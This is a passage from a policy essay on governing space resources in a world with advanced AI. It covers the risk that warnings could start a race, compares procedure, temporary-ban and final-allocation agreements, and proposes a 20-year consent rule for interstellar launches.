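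Some of the uncertainty about which countries will lead may already be gone. In a podcast described in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also ask whether the United States could use that lead to offset faster industrial growth in China. If the United States led in launch capacity and China led in industrial growth, neither could be sure of winning overall, and both would still have something to trade. But countries that lead in neither have less to offer every year.

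Better AI could also make late bargaining easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that see both sides' secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. This would help two sides find a deal that benefits both, but it wouldn't make a deal attractive to a leader that could take everything.

### Starting the race by warning of it

Campaigners for space rules have to explain why the rules matter, but a government that hears how much a first mover could gain may decide to become one. Stone has held back his model of how to build a Dyson swarm partly for this reason. He is unsure how to handle the danger of telling people that swarms are easier to build than they thought.

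Secrecy probably wouldn't delay a first mover for long. Armstrong and Sandberg published their calculation in 2013, and an AI system able to run a space industry could repeat it. Secrecy would also keep the warning from governments with no space programme, which need it most because they are the least likely to work it out for themselves. Campaigners can discuss who should decide and what counts as a resource grab without publishing construction schedules.

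The publicity objection shows that two parts of the case for early rules are in tension. A clause on interstellar missions might pass easily while few people are paying attention, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also want experts in space law to understand how much AI could change their field. A government that understood the stakes would bargain harder, but one that signed without understanding them might not feel bound once it learned what it had given up. An agreement that governments understood would take longer to reach but would probably last longer.

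### Three kinds of early decision

Governments could settle a *procedure* for deciding later, such as who has to consent to a launch. They could adopt a *temporary prohibition*, so that nobody acts before a certain date or decision. Or they could agree on a *final allocation* of who gets what. All three would be useless if one group already ruled the Earth, but the other objections affect them differently:

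| Objection | Procedure | Temporary prohibition | Final allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong leader could ignore it | Leader must keep consulting others | Rivals must spot a breach while they can still respond | Leader must respect others' shares indefinitely |
| A bad rule may stick | A bad voting rule could block later reform | Harm is limited if the ban expires | Mistakes could last as long as the claims |
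| Better AI could do it later | AI can advise, but people still need a way to decide | A ban gives AI time to help | AI could design a better division, but the winner may reject it |
| Publicity may start a race | Little to race for | People may rush to act before the ban or when it ends | People may rush to build up claims unless shares are already fixed |

The hardest question is whether to settle the final allocation of space resources early. Early agreement would help most here, because a party that had already won would refuse to negotiate. But present ignorance would also do the most harm, since nobody yet knows how to count digital minds or what most galaxies would be good for.

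Governments could get much of the benefit of an equal split by agreeing only on a minimum share. Suppose two equally matched rivals promise that the loser will get at least 20%, without specifying which asteroids or stars. In the square-root model, each side's expected value rises from 0.50 with no deal to 0.67, compared with 0.71 under an equal split. The minimum share therefore provides more than 80% of the benefit of equal shares. It is also easier to keep, because the winner would gain only about a third as much by breaking it as by breaking an equal split. Countries outside the deal would not benefit and would need minimum shares of their own.

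Governments can research the details of a division now and decide on them later. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests working out a good replacement for the present treatment of space as a commons, in case the value of space resources causes that treatment to break down. Negotiators who suddenly needed a plan would then have one to start from.

### A consent rule for interstellar launches

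Under a rule requiring consent for interstellar launches, governments would promise not to launch or license any craft that could settle or build in another star system unless a large majority of states, including the main space powers, agreed. Verified science missions would be exempt. The rule would lapse after 20 years unless governments renewed it. It could also require uncrewed craft to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch, an idea from 80,000 Hours.

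Governments would give up almost nothing by making the promise today. The only craft leaving the solar system are five American science probes, none of which can build anything. 80,000 Hours suggests that governments may find such distant questions easier to settle than asteroid mining. It reasons that any one nation is less likely than humanity to survive into the far future, so it cares less about gains there and may use its vote to show goodwill. 80,000 Hours admits that governments may not behave this way in practice. Making the promise when there is little to give up is also weak evidence that a government will keep it once it has more to lose.

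The rule wouldn't need a new treaty, which the United States currently opposes. Forethought points out that any new domestic law could include it as a clause. If the United States and China each added it to their launch licensing rules, it would cover most of the organisations that might build an interstellar probe in the next few decades.

Under the rule, anyone planning a launch would have to explain it beforehand, and an engineer who learned of a secret probe could report a clear breach. People would have more time to decide what they wanted to send to other stars, but about three galaxies would move out of reach for each year of delay.

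The rule would not cover the asteroids, the lunar ice or the Sun's light, so a first mover could still take most of the solar system without breaking the rule. It also could not bring back a probe that someone launched anyway. And a government that had already taken control of the solar system could use the rule to stop everyone else's probes, then ignore the rule when it was ready to launch its own.
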